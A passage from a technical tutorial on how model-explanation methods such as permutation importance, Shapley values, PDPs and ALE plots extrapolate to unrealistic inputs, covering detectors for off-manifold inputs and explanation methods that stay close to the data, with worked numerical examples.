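The last term is close to zero by assumption. The well-populated part of the data nearest to (1.5, −1.5) is the centre, 2.12 away. The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ both have a slope of 1, so they can differ there by at most 4.24, and they actually differ by 3. They agree at (1.5, 1.5), where there are many real rows nearby.

This is an upper limit, so models' predictions may differ little even at a distant input. If an analyst knows that the relation is linear, a distant input may be harmless. *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, a later response, argues that researchers are usually unsure of the functional form and, when they are, should prefer measures based on the data. The proof also does not cover step functions, and therefore trees and forests, whose predictions jump at the edge of every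 leaf.

### Leverage and Hotelling's T²

For a linear regression the usual distance measure is leverage,

$$h(x) = x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x,$$

where $X$ contains the training rows, a column of ones for the intercept, and any squared or interaction terms. Leverage times the noise variance is the variance of the prediction at $x$. Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022), in *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, give two common limits: the highest leverage of any training row, and two or three times the average. At (1.5, −1.5) the leverage is 0.046. The highest value among 1,000 rows would typically be about 0.016, and three times the average is 0.009.

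The first limit, the highest leverage in the training data, forms an ellipse around the convex hull. An input with leverage above this limit must be outside the hull, but an input below it can be outside too. The limit therefore doesn't guarantee that users stay within the convex hull, although JMP's developers describe it that way in the talk.

For other kinds of model, JMP uses Hotelling's $T^2$, the squared Mahalanobis distance with the mean and covariance estimated from the training rows. $T^2$ is 45 at (1.5, −1.5). Only one real row in a thousand exceeds 13.8, and about one in six billion exceeds 45. JMP sets its limit at the average $T^2$ of the training rows plus three standard deviations, which is 8 for two normal features.

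For the ten correlated features used in the earlier sections, JMP's limit is 23.4. This limit flags about 1% of real rows and 37% of rows with one shuffled column. Hooker's score flags only about a fifth of the rows with one shuffled column, even when the analyst knows the score exactly.

$T^2$ requires inverting the covariance matrix, which is impossible if there are more features than rows. JMP therefore uses a weighted average,

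$$\hat\Sigma = (1-\lambda)\,\hat U + \lambda\,\hat D,$$

where $\hat U$ is the sample covariance and $\hat D$ keeps only the variances. The weight $\lambda$ is large when data are scarce, since correlations in a small sample may be due to chance. The cost is that real correlations count for less. With $\lambda = 0.8$, (1.5, −1.5) would have a $T^2$ of 5.5 against a limit of 8.6 and would pass. In simulations by Ash and colleagues, false alarms stayed below 5%, but the method missed most violations when there were 100 features and far fewer rows.

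In their example without such a limit, a linear regression predicted the progression of diabetes from ten features, and JMP searched for the input with the highest prediction. The input it found had a leverage of 8.62, compared with a maximum of 0.18 in the training data. It combined high LDL cholesterol with low total cholesterol, which is impossible because the total includes LDL.

### Density and nearest neighbours

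Kernel density estimation places a small bump, or kernel $\kappa$, on every training row and averages their heights at $x$:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \kappa(x, x_i).$$

With Gaussian kernels 0.3 wide, the estimated density is about 0.000002 at (1.5, −1.5) and 0.26 at the centre of the data. The true density at (1.5, −1.5) is about 30,000 times lower than the estimate. This error hardly matters for detection, because analysts usually set the limit at a low percentile of the estimates for held-out real rows, and both values are far below it.

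A simpler score is the distance to the $k$-th nearest training row. The row nearest to (1.5, −1.5) is about 1.2 away, while a typical real row has a neighbour within 0.05. Burger used the distance to the tenth neighbour on measurements of breast tumours, with a limit that flags about 10% of real rows. For mean radius and mean perimeter, which have a correlation of 0.998, the limit flagged 66.4% of inputs made with independent noise and 11.7% of those made with noise that had the same covariance as the data. For radius and texture, which have a correlation of 0.31, the rates were 7.5% and 7.3%.

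Unlike $T^2$, both scores can follow data of any shape. For this reason, JMP's developers are considering a nearest-neighbour check to catch inputs in the gaps between clusters. But both scores depend on how the analyst scales the features, and they lose power in tables with many features, where one wrong value among 100 changes the distances very little.

### Disagreement between models

An analyst can also train $B$ models and measure how much their predictions vary:

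$$s^2(x) = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(f_b(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2.$$

This is the only detector here that uses predictions instead of inputs, and it can show that an unusual input is harmless. For example, when linear regressions are fitted to different samples of 1,000 rows with noise of 0.1, the standard deviation of their predictions at (1.5, −1.5) is 0.02, so if the relation is linear, the predictions are all nearly right.

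If it isn't, they all make similar errors, as Hooker and Mentch's forests did, and comparing their predictions doesn't reveal the problem. Comparing the trees within one forest can reveal more. In the earlier example, the trees' predictions at (0.9, 0.1) have a standard deviation of 0.35, although the noise is only 0.05. However, trees' predictions also vary for ordinary inputs with noisy outcomes.

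King and Zeng criticise comparing only convenient models, such as one formula with different control variables. An ensemble of different kinds of model is a better test, provided all the models fit the data well.

### Real rows against perturbed rows

An analyst can replace the uniform rows in the training data of Hooker's classifier with shuffled rows, or with the inputs of any other explanation. The ideal output is then $q(x)/(q(x)+p(x))$, where $q$ is the density of the replacement rows. At (1.5, −1.5) the density of shuffled rows is about 270 million times that of real ones, so the output should be almost exactly 1. The classifier has to be flexible enough to learn this difference. A logistic regression on $x_1$ and $x_2$ would give every input a score of 0.5, because shuffling leaves each feature's own distribution unchanged. Adding the product $x_1x_2$ as a third input would help.

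The classifier's accuracy on held-out rows also measures how distinguishable the explanation's inputs are, overall, from real data. At 50%, the classifier cannot distinguish them. For the shuffled pair, the best possible classifier is about 75% accurate. *SHLIME* (2025) found that LIME's inputs were clearly distinguishable from the original data in a principal component plot. A dishonest developer can use the same kind of classifier to make a biased model give innocuous outputs on the inputs used to explain it.

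### The empty centre of a ring

| Detector | (1.5, −1.5) in the correlated pair | Centre of the ring |
|---|---|---|
| Range check | misses it | misses it |
| Convex hull | catches it | misses it |
| Leverage with linear terms, or $T^2$ | catches it | misses it |
| Kernel density | catches it | catches it if the kernels are narrow |
| Nearest neighbours | catches it | catches it |
| Disagreement between models | depends on the models | depends on the models |
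| Flexible classifier, real against shuffled | catches it | catches it |

King and Zeng recommend using a distance measure alongside the hull test to catch inputs in such a void.

Leverage can detect the centre of a ring of data with radius 1 if the regression includes the squares of both features. If the ring is only slightly noisy, $x_1^2+x_2^2$ is close to 1 in every row, so the centre's value of 0 is extreme. Kernel density can fail if the kernels are too wide. On this ring, Gaussian kernels wider than about 0.6 give the centre a higher density than the ring.

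### From single inputs to a whole explanation

To check a permutation importance score, the analyst first runs a detector on every shuffled row. Write $\Delta_i$ for the rise in loss on row $i$ and $F$ for the set of flagged rows. Three numbers are useful:

$$\frac{|F|}{N}, \qquad \frac{\sum_{i\in F}\Delta_i}{\sum_{i}\Delta_i}, \qquad \frac{1}{N-|F|}\sum_{i\notin F}\Delta_i.$$

A detector can be used to calculate the share of inputs it flags, the share of the score that those inputs contribute, and the score without them. The flagged inputs' share of the score can be much larger than their share of the inputs. Suppose that the outcome equals $x_1$ in the correlated pair, that the model predicts it perfectly, and that the detector uses the 99.9% limit of 13.8. The detector then flags 25% of the shuffled rows, and these contribute 68% of the importance of $x_1$.

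Dropping the flagged rows lowers the importance of $x_1$ from 2 to 0.86, although the model made no errors on them. Shuffled rows usually end up far from the data because the feature's value changed a lot, which also changes the prediction a lot. Dropping these rows therefore biases the score downwards, but only for features that depend on others. If the outcome also included an independent feature with a coefficient of 0.8, it would keep nearly all of its score of 1.28 and wrongly rank above $x_1$.

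*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) multiplies the model's score for each altered image by an estimate of how likely the image is to come from the original distribution. This avoids a sharp cutoff but still gives the least weight to the largest changes.

For marginal Shapley values, the analyst can drop flagged rows from the average that defines each $v(S)$. The Shapley values still add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. But the remaining background rows are those that fit the features in $S$, so the results move towards conditional Shapley values, which measure something different. Some sets of features may have no rows left.

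A drop in the score is therefore poor evidence of extrapolation error. It is more informative to keep every row and recalculate the score for several models that are equally accurate on real data. If the contribution of the flagged rows varies greatly between models, the score depends on how each model extrapolates.

### How far explanation inputs are from the data

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, compared ways of filling in the parts of a time series that an explanation leaves out. They used kernel density, Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two samples through the average similarity of their members:

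$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z,z') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,z).$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are real inputs, $z$ and $z'$ are altered ones, and $k$ is a kernel. The results for one of their synthetic datasets were:

| How the gaps are filled | Log density (higher is closer) | KL divergence (lower is closer) | MMD (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | −90.1 | 0.399 | 0.167 |
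| Averages | −83.0 | 0.325 | 0.111 |
| Random values from the data | −100.1 | 0.498 | 0.009 |
| TimeX++, their trained generator | −57.9 | 0.060 | 0.078 |

Random values are the worst choice by the first two measures and the best by the third. The kernel's width may explain this. If the kernel is very wide, $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ is approximately the squared distance between the two samples' averages divided by the squared kernel width. Random values from the data leave the averages almost unchanged even if they make a jagged series that no sensor would record. For the same reason, shuffling a column would barely change MMD with a wide kernel. TimeX++ has an advantage on KL divergence because its training penalises it.

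On US census data, Burger found that a nearest-neighbour detector flagged 35.9% of LIME's inputs as off-manifold, compared with 10.1% of real held-out rows. When Burger took the 150 training rows nearest to a person and shuffled all their columns, the detector flagged only 4.8%, probably because those rows came from a dense part of the data and stayed there after shuffling.

### Whether a flag predicts a wrong explanation

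The same experiment tested whether such flags go along with worse explanations. On nearby real rows, LIME's simple model matched the forest it was explaining less closely, with a mean squared difference of 0.0172, compared with 0.0064 when the simple model was fitted to unshuffled neighbours. But LIME also sampled from a much wider area, which could account for the difference.

The shuffled neighbourhoods are a cleaner comparison. Shuffling all columns changed the top-ranked feature in 20.4% of explanations, while drawing a new unshuffled sample changed it in 8.0%. Yet the share of flagged inputs rose only from 4.2% to 4.8%, and the disagreement with the forest hardly changed. The detector therefore gave almost no sign that the explanations had changed. The experiment did not show which explanations were right.

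*TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) presents a test for unreliable permutation scores. The test measures the average distance between a shuffled row and the training rows that share its leaves in a random forest, then compares it with the distance after shuffling an added column of independent random noise. A low p-value means that shuffling the feature makes the forest rely on unusually distant training rows.

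In simulations with 500 rows, the test gave p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002 for two features with a correlation of 0.75, and median p-values well above 0.5 for independent features. It also detected two features that form a ring. It failed in high dimensions because all the distances became similar.

Foote and Krizanc judged the test by comparing ordinary permutation importance with a conditional version, which shuffles a feature only among rows where the other features are similar. Low p-values coincided with large gaps between the two. But large gaps can occur even when the model extrapolates correctly everywhere. For a perfect linear model with coefficients of 1 and a correlation of 0.75 between features, the ordinary importance is 2 and the fully conditional importance is 0.875. The test may therefore have predicted dependence between features more than errors in the scores.

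Zheng and colleagues knew the correct answers for their synthetic series because they built the series around patterns that determine the class. When they removed the term that keeps TimeX++'s inputs close to the data, the method's accuracy in finding those patterns fell from 0.891 to 0.830 on one dataset and from 0.759 to 0.748 on another, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This suggests that realistic inputs help at least a little, but it doesn't show that a detector can identify wrong explanations.

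No detector that uses only the inputs could reliably identify when extrapolation distorts a model's feature ranking. In Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation, a linear regression ranked the features correctly and a random forest did not, but range, hull, $T^2$, density and nearest-neighbour checks would score the shuffled rows identically for both models. Disagreement between models could in principle distinguish the two cases, but not if the models share a bias, as the forests did.

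## Explanation methods that stay close to the data

An analyst can try to avoid creating unrealistic inputs instead of looking for them afterwards. For example, the analyst can replace a feature's value only with values that fit the rest of the row. Other options are to estimate the expectations that conditional Shapley values require, change a feature in small steps, give unlikely inputs little weight, or train a new model without the feature. Nearly all of these methods take more work than shuffling a column, and several lower the scores of correlated features even when there was no extrapolation error.

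### Plausible replacements

Conditional permutation importance replaces $x_{ij}$, the value of feature $j$ in row $i$, with a random draw from the distribution of that feature among cases with the same other features. If $x_i^{c,j}$ is the resulting row, the score is

$$\mathrm{VI}_j^{C} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{c,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

In 2008, Strobl and colleagues proposed a version of permutation importance for random forests that shuffles a feature only among rows with similar values of the features correlated with it.

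For two standard normal features with correlation 0.9, the distribution of $x_1$ given $x_2$ is normal with mean $0.9x_2$ and variance 0.19. Drawing new values of $x_1$ from this distribution gives pairs with the same distribution as real ones, so 5% of them are outside the 95% ellipse, compared with 46% after ordinary shuffling. But the new values of $x_1$ are also closer to the old ones. The average squared change falls from 2 to 0.38, and so does the average score per row if the model's coefficient for $x_1$ is 1.

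With real data the analyst has to estimate the conditional distribution. A simple method shuffles residuals:

1. Train a regression to predict $x_j$ from the other features.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual value in each row to get the residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the rows.
4. Add each shuffled residual to the prediction for its new row.

This works if the residuals have the same distribution everywhere, which is not true of the copula pair, whose values lie between 0 and 1. In a row with $x_2 = 0.5$ and $x_1 = 0.79$, the expected value of $x_1$ is 0.5, so the residual is 0.29. In a row with $x_2 = 0.95$, the expected value is 0.91, and adding that residual gives 1.20, which is impossible. Borgonovo and colleagues show the same problem in a plot for a correlation of 0.95, where some of the new points fall outside the unit square.

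To fix this, they first convert every feature to normal scores, replacing each value with the standard normal value at the same percentile. The analyst then shuffles residuals on that scale and converts the results back. On the normal scale, the residual in the example is 0.8 and the expected value in the other row is 1.48. The sum, 2.28, converts back to 0.99, which is plausible alongside 0.95. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows have the same distribution as the original ones if a Gaussian copula describes the dependence between the features.

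They tested this on Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation. At a correlation of 0.9, the scores for the linear regression and the neural network nearly matched the correct conditional importance of every feature. The forest's scores varied more, but it also predicted less accurately. The simulation uses a Gaussian copula, so the method's assumption held exactly.

There is no such guarantee for the Boston house values. In the regression with products of features, the score for the share of land zoned for large plots fell from about 220 to 0.72. Some decrease is normal with conditional replacements, but the long tail of implausible predictions also disappeared, which is better evidence that extrapolation had inflated the original score.

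The method fails completely on the ring of data from earlier sections. At any value of $x_2$, the ring has one point on the left and one on the right, at equal distances from the centre. The expected value of $x_1$ given $x_2$ is therefore always zero, and each residual equals $x_1$ itself. Shuffling the residuals is then the same as shuffling the column, and about two thirds of the new points are again well off the ring. A Gaussian copula can't describe this kind of dependence.

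### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are artificial copies of the features, which statisticians introduced to select features while limiting false discoveries. The analyst generates them without using the outcome and ensures that swapping any set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of features and knockoffs unchanged. Replacing one column with its knockoff therefore produces rows that follow the data distribution.

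Copies that satisfy this condition are difficult to generate unless the features are normally distributed. Borgonovo and colleagues note that standard knockoffs do not match the data distribution in most realistic cases, so the model still has to extrapolate. The same conversion to normal scores helps here too, again with a proof for data with a Gaussian copula. In the ten-feature simulation, these Gaussian knockoffs also gave nearly correct scores for the linear regression and the network.

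On the Boston data, knockoffs lowered the zoning feature's score only to 54, while conditional draws lowered it to 0.72. According to Borgonovo and colleagues, the two methods have the same expected score when the copula assumption holds. But the scores match only if a feature and its knockoff are also independent given the other features, which the definition of knockoffs doesn't ensure. With ten standard normal features and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, the simplest knockoff construction gives a feature with coefficient 1 an average score of 0.40, while conditional draws give 0.22. This dependence can at most double a score in a regression that is linear in each feature, so it can't explain the gap between 0.72 and 54. At least one of the two methods must have drawn values from the wrong distribution.

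### Estimating conditional Shapley values

Marginal Shapley values for the same regression were also implausible. Borgonovo and colleagues describe a house with a predicted value of 6.0 whose property tax rate had a Shapley value of 448. The calculation included a prediction of about −1,000 for a spliced input.

Conditional Shapley values avoid off-manifold inputs, but they require the expected prediction for every set $S$ of known features. Frye and colleagues developed two ways to estimate it. The generative method fills in the missing features using a variational autoencoder, which has one neural network (the encoder) that compresses a row into a few hidden variables and another (the decoder) that reconstructs the row from them. A second encoder infers the hidden variables from the known features alone. The method samples hidden variables from this second encoder, decodes them into a full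 row and takes the missing features from that row. The value $v(S)$ is the average prediction over many rows completed this way.

The supervised method doesn't fill in anything. It trains a second network $g$, called a surrogate, on real rows in which a special value, −1, replaces the missing features. The surrogate learns to predict what the original model outputs for the full row, by minimising

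$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - g(x_S))^2\big].$$

The conditional mean minimizes expected squared error, so a well-trained surrogate outputs $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S]$, the conditional value function. The original model needs to predict only for real rows.

Frye and colleagues used the same squared error to compare the methods on test data:

| Data | Splicing rows | Generative | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
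| Abalone | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Drug use | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| US census | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.012 |

Even a perfect estimate has some error here, because the known features don't fully determine the prediction. The drug data have ten yes-or-no features, so Frye and colleagues could calculate this minimum error, which is 0.0436. Subtracting it leaves an error in the value function of about 0.020 for splicing, 0.010 for the generative method and 0.0005 for the supervised one. Splicing's larger error is not evidence against marginal Shapley values, because splicing estimates a different quantity.

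The supervised method was more accurate on all four datasets and needed about a tenth as many model evaluations. But every new model needs its own surrogate, whereas one autoencoder can serve any model trained on the same data. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that training the surrogate is even harder than training the original model, because the surrogate has to predict well from every possible set of features.

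Conditional estimators can also extrapolate. Take the 25-year-old stroke patient from an earlier section, in a dataset where every other stroke patient is over 50. Once age and diagnosis are both known, there are no similar patients to estimate the missing blood pressure from, so the estimate depends on how the autoencoder or surrogate generalises from older stroke patients and healthy young people. The original model no longer receives an impossible input, but the explanation still relies on a prediction made without similar data. Shuffling residuals has the same weakness, because the regression for $x_j$ must extrapolate when the other features have an unusual combination of values.

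### A pretrained model for every set of features

Another method fits a separate regression for each set of features, rather than one surrogate for all sets. This is usually more accurate but requires $2^d$ regressions for $d$ features. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, reduce the computation by using TabPFN, the pretrained transformer that predicts from a table without further training. For each set $S$, they give TabPFN the columns in $S$ as inputs and the original model's predictions as the outcome to learn.

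On the abalone data, which has eight features, TabPFN took about four minutes on a graphics processor. The best earlier method, a variational autoencoder, took about 12 hours on an ordinary processor and had a 3.3% higher error. On census data with 14 features, which form 16,384 possible sets of features, TabPFN took about three days. Tree-based regressions took up to 35 days and were slightly more accurate.

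Olsen and Christensen conclude that where TabPFN isn't the best method, it is only marginally worse, but their results for wine quality don't support this. The model being explained there was a random forest. Separate forests estimated its conditional expectations with an error of 0.071, while the TabPFN versions had errors between 0.129 and 0.145. Treating the features as independent also gave 0.145. A forest's predictions jump at the edges of its leaves, and TabPFN seems to smooth over these jumps. Olsen and Christensen repeat the advice from an earlier comparison to choose an estimator similar to the model it has to imitate.

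TabPFN can also handle blank entries, so one shortcut is to give it the full table once and leave the unknown columns blank in the rows to predict. On the abalone data, this raised the error from 1.14 to 5.8 for one version of TabPFN, probably because its training data contained few tables with entire columns missing.

Better estimates of the value function don't show how uncertain the final importance scores are. Gnasso calculates confidence intervals for global conditional importance, using a copula to model the dependence between features. In a simulation with the wrong type of copula, the 95% intervals for the two dependent features contained the true value 80% and 88% of the time. With the right type and a correlation of 0.9, they contained it 73% and 68% of the time, and larger samples did not fix this. Gnasso recommends a single score for the whole group when features are this strongly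 correlated.

### Splices restricted to the manifold

Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap, a compromise between marginal and conditional values. Two of them had also co-written the best-known defence of marginal values. ManifoldShap splices rows as the marginal value function does, but averages only over the splices that lie in a region $\mathcal Z$ around the data:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in \mathcal{Z}\big].$$

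In practice, a classifier determines which splices are inside $\mathcal Z$. The region could be all points where the estimated density is above a threshold. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside $\mathcal Z$, their averages also differ by at most $\delta$, regardless of what they predict elsewhere.

The result depends on the size of $\mathcal Z$. The earlier models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $10x_1 - 9x_2$ show this at the input (2, 2), when the features are always both 2 or both −2. If $\mathcal Z$ is a narrow band around the line $x_1 = x_2$, it excludes (2, −2) and (−2, 2), and both features get the value 1 in every model, even in $x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. If $\mathcal Z$ is wide enough to include those points, the values for the third model return to 20 and −18. No width both fully protects against off-manifold behaviour and gives zero credit to every unused feature.

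Taufiq and colleagues measured this trade-off with two normal features whose correlation was 0.85. When the model's output was $x_1$, ManifoldShap ranked the unused $x_2$ first for 4% of the inputs, compared with more than 30% for conditional values and none for marginal values. They then added $5x_2$ to the model's predictions outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. After this change, marginal values ranked $x_2$ first for more than half of the inputs, while ManifoldShap did so for about 10%.

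Another test used records of 6,172 criminal defendants and a deliberately biased classifier that relied only on race for realistic inputs but on two unrelated columns elsewhere. Marginal values ranked an unrelated column first more often than they ranked race first. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an unrelated column first. However, ManifoldShap used the same region that determined when the classifier switched columns. A real auditor would have to guess where a dishonest developer had put that region's boundary.

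### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots show how predictions change with one feature, as PDPs do, but move each row only a short distance. The analyst divides the range of feature $j$ into intervals with edges $z_0 < z_1 < \dots < z_K$. For each row in an interval, the analyst sets the feature to the interval's lower edge, then to its upper edge, and records the change in the prediction. The plot adds up the average changes:

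$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(z_m) = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,x_{ij}\in(z_{k-1},z_k]}\Big[f\big(z_k, x_{i,-j}\big) - f\big(z_{k-1}, x_{i,-j}\big)\Big],$$

where $n_k$ is the number of rows in interval $k$ and $x_{i,-j}$ is row $i$ without feature $j$. Software usually also shifts the curve so that its average is zero.

A small example has six rows of $(x_1, x_2)$: (1, 2), (2, 1), (4, 5), (5, 4), (7, 8) and (8, 7). The true value is $2x_1 + x_2$. The trained model is correct near the data but predicts 12 too much wherever $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$ by more than 4. The intervals for $x_1$ run from 0 to 3, 3 to 6 and 6 to 9.

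| Interval | Rows | Change in prediction for each row | ALE at the upper edge | Rise of the PDP since $x_1 = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | (1, 2), (2, 1) | 6 and 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 to 6 | (4, 5), (5, 4) | 6 and 6 | 12 | 14 |
| 6 to 9 | (7, 8), (8, 7) | 6 and 6 | 18 | 24 |

For the row (7, 8), the ALE calculation runs the model at (6, 8) and (9, 8), which are both close enough to the data for the model to be accurate. The PDP at $x_1 = 9$ also includes (9, 1), (9, 2) and (9, 4), where the model is inaccurate. The ALE curve therefore has the correct slope of 2, while the PDP bends upwards. ALE needs only two predictions per row and no additional model.

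Narrow intervals contain few rows, so their averages are noisy, but rows move further in wide ones. With the copula pair and ten equal intervals, a row moves by at most 0.1. At a correlation of 0.9, this is a small step, because the values of $x_1$ that occur with $x_2 = 0.5$ have a standard deviation of 0.16. At a correlation of 0.99, the standard deviation is 0.056, and the same steps often take rows outside the data.

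When features determine each other exactly, even the shortest step in one feature alone leaves the data. The models $x_1$, $x_2$ and $10x_1 - 9x_2$ agree on every real row with $x_1 = x_2$, but their ALE curves for $x_1$ have slopes of 1, 0 and 10. Under exact constraints, ALE therefore depends on the model's off-manifold behaviour as much as marginal Shapley values do.

Borgonovo and colleagues also conclude that ALE doesn't fully avoid extrapolation, but their evidence is less convincing. They turned ALE into an importance score by averaging half the squared change across each interval. In the ten-feature simulation, the scores and their ranking were far from the correct conditional ones. But for a linear effect with coefficient 1 and ten intervals, this score is $\tfrac12(0.1)^2 = 0.005$ whatever the correlation, while the correct value for independent features is 0.083. The score would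 therefore be far too low even if the model were perfect everywhere. Another of their scores, which averages squared slopes instead of squared changes, ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ level with $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$. That ranking is correct if importance means the size of a coefficient, but not if it means what a feature adds to the others.

An ALE curve also depends on the population. *Common Functional Decompositions Can Misattribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues, 2025) uses the model $x_1x_2$ as an example. The curve for $x_1$ has slope $\mu$ in a population where $x_2$ averages $\mu$, so it is flat where $x_2$ averages 0. Someone comparing the curves for two hospitals might conclude that the hospitals treat patients differently, when only their patients differ. The PDP for this model changes in the same way.

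### Weighting by density

Hooker's functional ANOVA of 2007 allows distant inputs but gives them little weight. It splits the model into a constant, an effect for each feature and interactions:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots$$

Without further rules there are infinitely many ways to do this, since any effect could be moved into an interaction. Hooker's method chooses the components $g_S$ that minimise

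$$\int \Big(f(x) - \sum_S g_S(x_S)\Big)^2 w(x)\,dx,$$

subject to the condition that each component is uncorrelated, under the weight $w$, with the components for smaller sets of the same features. The interaction of $x_1$ and $x_2$, for instance, must be uncorrelated with the separate effects of $x_1$ and of $x_2$. If $w$ is the data density $p(x)$, a prediction for a retired child has almost no influence on the result.

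To get only the effect of $x_1$, Hooker and Mentch describe a smaller problem:

$$\min_{f_1,\,f_{-1}} \int \big(f(x) - f_1(x_1) - f_{-1}(x_{-1})\big)^2\, p(x)\,dx.$$

The function $f_{-1}$ accounts for everything the other features explain. Suppose the model is $f(x) = x_2$ and the two features are standard normals with correlation 0.9. The best fit using $f_1$ alone would be $f_1(x_1) = 0.9x_1$, although the model ignores $x_1$. When $f_{-1}$ is included, the fit is exact, with $f_{-1}(x_2) = x_2$ and $f_1 = 0$.

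Hooker approximated the integral using points spread over the feature space, so he needed an estimate of $p(x)$ at each point. Such estimates are rarely accurate with many features. If the estimated density is too high in a region without data, the model's errors there affect the result again. The chapter *Functional Decomposition* suggests starting with a uniform weight and cutting out regions without data. This only requires deciding where the data end, but that decision has the problems described in the section on Hooker's test.

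The components also depend on each other, so the analyst has to solve for all of them together, and ten features have 1,024 possible components. A simpler option is to fit an additive model, with one curve per feature, to the original model's predictions on real rows. The rows represent the data distribution, so the analyst doesn't need a density estimate. However, the additive model leaves out interactions and may not describe the original model well.

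Even with a perfect density estimate, the components can be hard to interpret. For the model $x_1x_2$ and the same two normal features, the effect of $x_1$ is $0.50(x_1^2 - 1)$, whereas it would be zero if the features were independent. The two features usually take similar values, so their product resembles a square, and the minimisation assigns much of the product to the separate effects.

The components are not unique if one feature determines another. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that a related decomposition is unique if there is no such exact relation and the remaining dependence is not too extreme.

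Recent work has made the calculation easier. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for categorical features that holds even when some combinations never occur in the data. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) extends this approach to continuous features and includes a fast explainer as a proof of concept.

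### Training a new model

All the methods so far explain an existing model. An analyst can instead remove a feature, train again, and measure how much accuracy is lost. Write $f^{-j}$ for a model trained without feature $j$, and $f^{\pi,j}$ for one trained on data in which someone has shuffled that feature. The scores for dropping a feature and for permuting and relearning are

$$\mathrm{VI}_j^{D} = \sum_i \Big[L\big(y_i, f^{-j}(x_i)\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big], \qquad \mathrm{VI}_j^{\pi L} = \sum_i \Big[L\big(y_i, f^{\pi,j}(x_i)\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\Big].$$

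Hooker and Mentch print the two losses in the opposite order, which would give a useful feature a negative score. They also define $\mathrm{VI}_j^{CL}$, a version that trains the model on conditional draws of the feature instead of shuffled values.

In each case, the old and new models make predictions only for real rows. Shuffling the feature before training makes it useless but keeps the number of columns the same. Hooker and Mentch consider this a fairer comparison than dropping the column, because the two models are then equally complex.

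This method requires training a new model for each feature, or several if the results vary between training runs. As with the bike rentals, the score doesn't measure how much the original model relies on the feature. For example, a rejected loan applicant who asks about the bank's model would learn little from a model the bank has never used.

### When features can replace each other

Hooker and Mentch's Theorem 2 shows that conditional draws and refitting measure nearly the same thing in linear models. Suppose least squares gives feature $j$ the coefficient $\hat\beta_j$, and each feature depends linearly on the others. Let $\delta_{ij}$ be the residual when the other features predict $x_{ij}$. Then, up to a small error from estimating the coefficients,

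$$\mathrm{VI}_j^{D} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{VI}_j^{\pi L} = \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{VI}_j^{CL} = \hat\beta_j^2\sum_i\delta_{ij}^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{VI}_j^{C} = 2\hat\beta_j^2\sum_i \mathrm{Var}\big(x_{ij}\mid x_{i,-j}\big).$$

The printed theorem gives the two relearning scores as twice the score for dropping the feature. This looks like a slip, because the proof shows that a model trained on a shuffled feature makes almost the same predictions as one trained without it.

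The five-row table from the first section, with the model $2x_1 + x_2$ and a correlation of 0.9, gives these totals:

| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the column | 80 | 20 |
| Draw conditional values | 15.2 | 3.8 |
| Drop the column and refit | 7.6 | 1.9 |

Refitting the regression without $x_1$ raises the coefficient of $x_2$ from 1 to 2.8 and recovers most of the lost accuracy. Dropping both features increases the squared error by 86, far more than the sum of the increases from dropping each one alone (7.6 and 1.9). If the two columns were identical, each would score zero, and an analyst who deleted every feature with a score of zero would delete both and lose the information they share.

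In Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation, conditional draws and all three kinds of refitting ranked the features similarly for forests, networks and linear models. All four methods ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ lower when their correlation was 0.9. This corrected the inflated importance of the two features in forests and networks, but left them ranked lower than their coefficients would suggest.

For a linear model, dividing the score for dropping a feature by $\sum_i\delta_{ij}^2$ recovers the squared coefficient. In the example, 7.6/1.9 is 4, the square of 2. But when features are nearly identical, both numbers in the division are very small, and for nonlinear models the correction isn't exact. Hooker and Mentch consider it more reliable to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then retrain. Ten features have 45 pairs, and larger groups of correlated features require more combinations,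 so an analyst has to decide in advance which features belong together.

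## Masked pixels, deleted words and edited activations

Images and texts have many more features than most tables, and each feature depends closely on its neighbours. Shuffling a single pixel rarely changes a prediction, so researchers usually cover or delete larger parts. In an occlusion test, an analyst covers one patch of an image and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. With text, the analyst deletes a word or replaces it with a placeholder.

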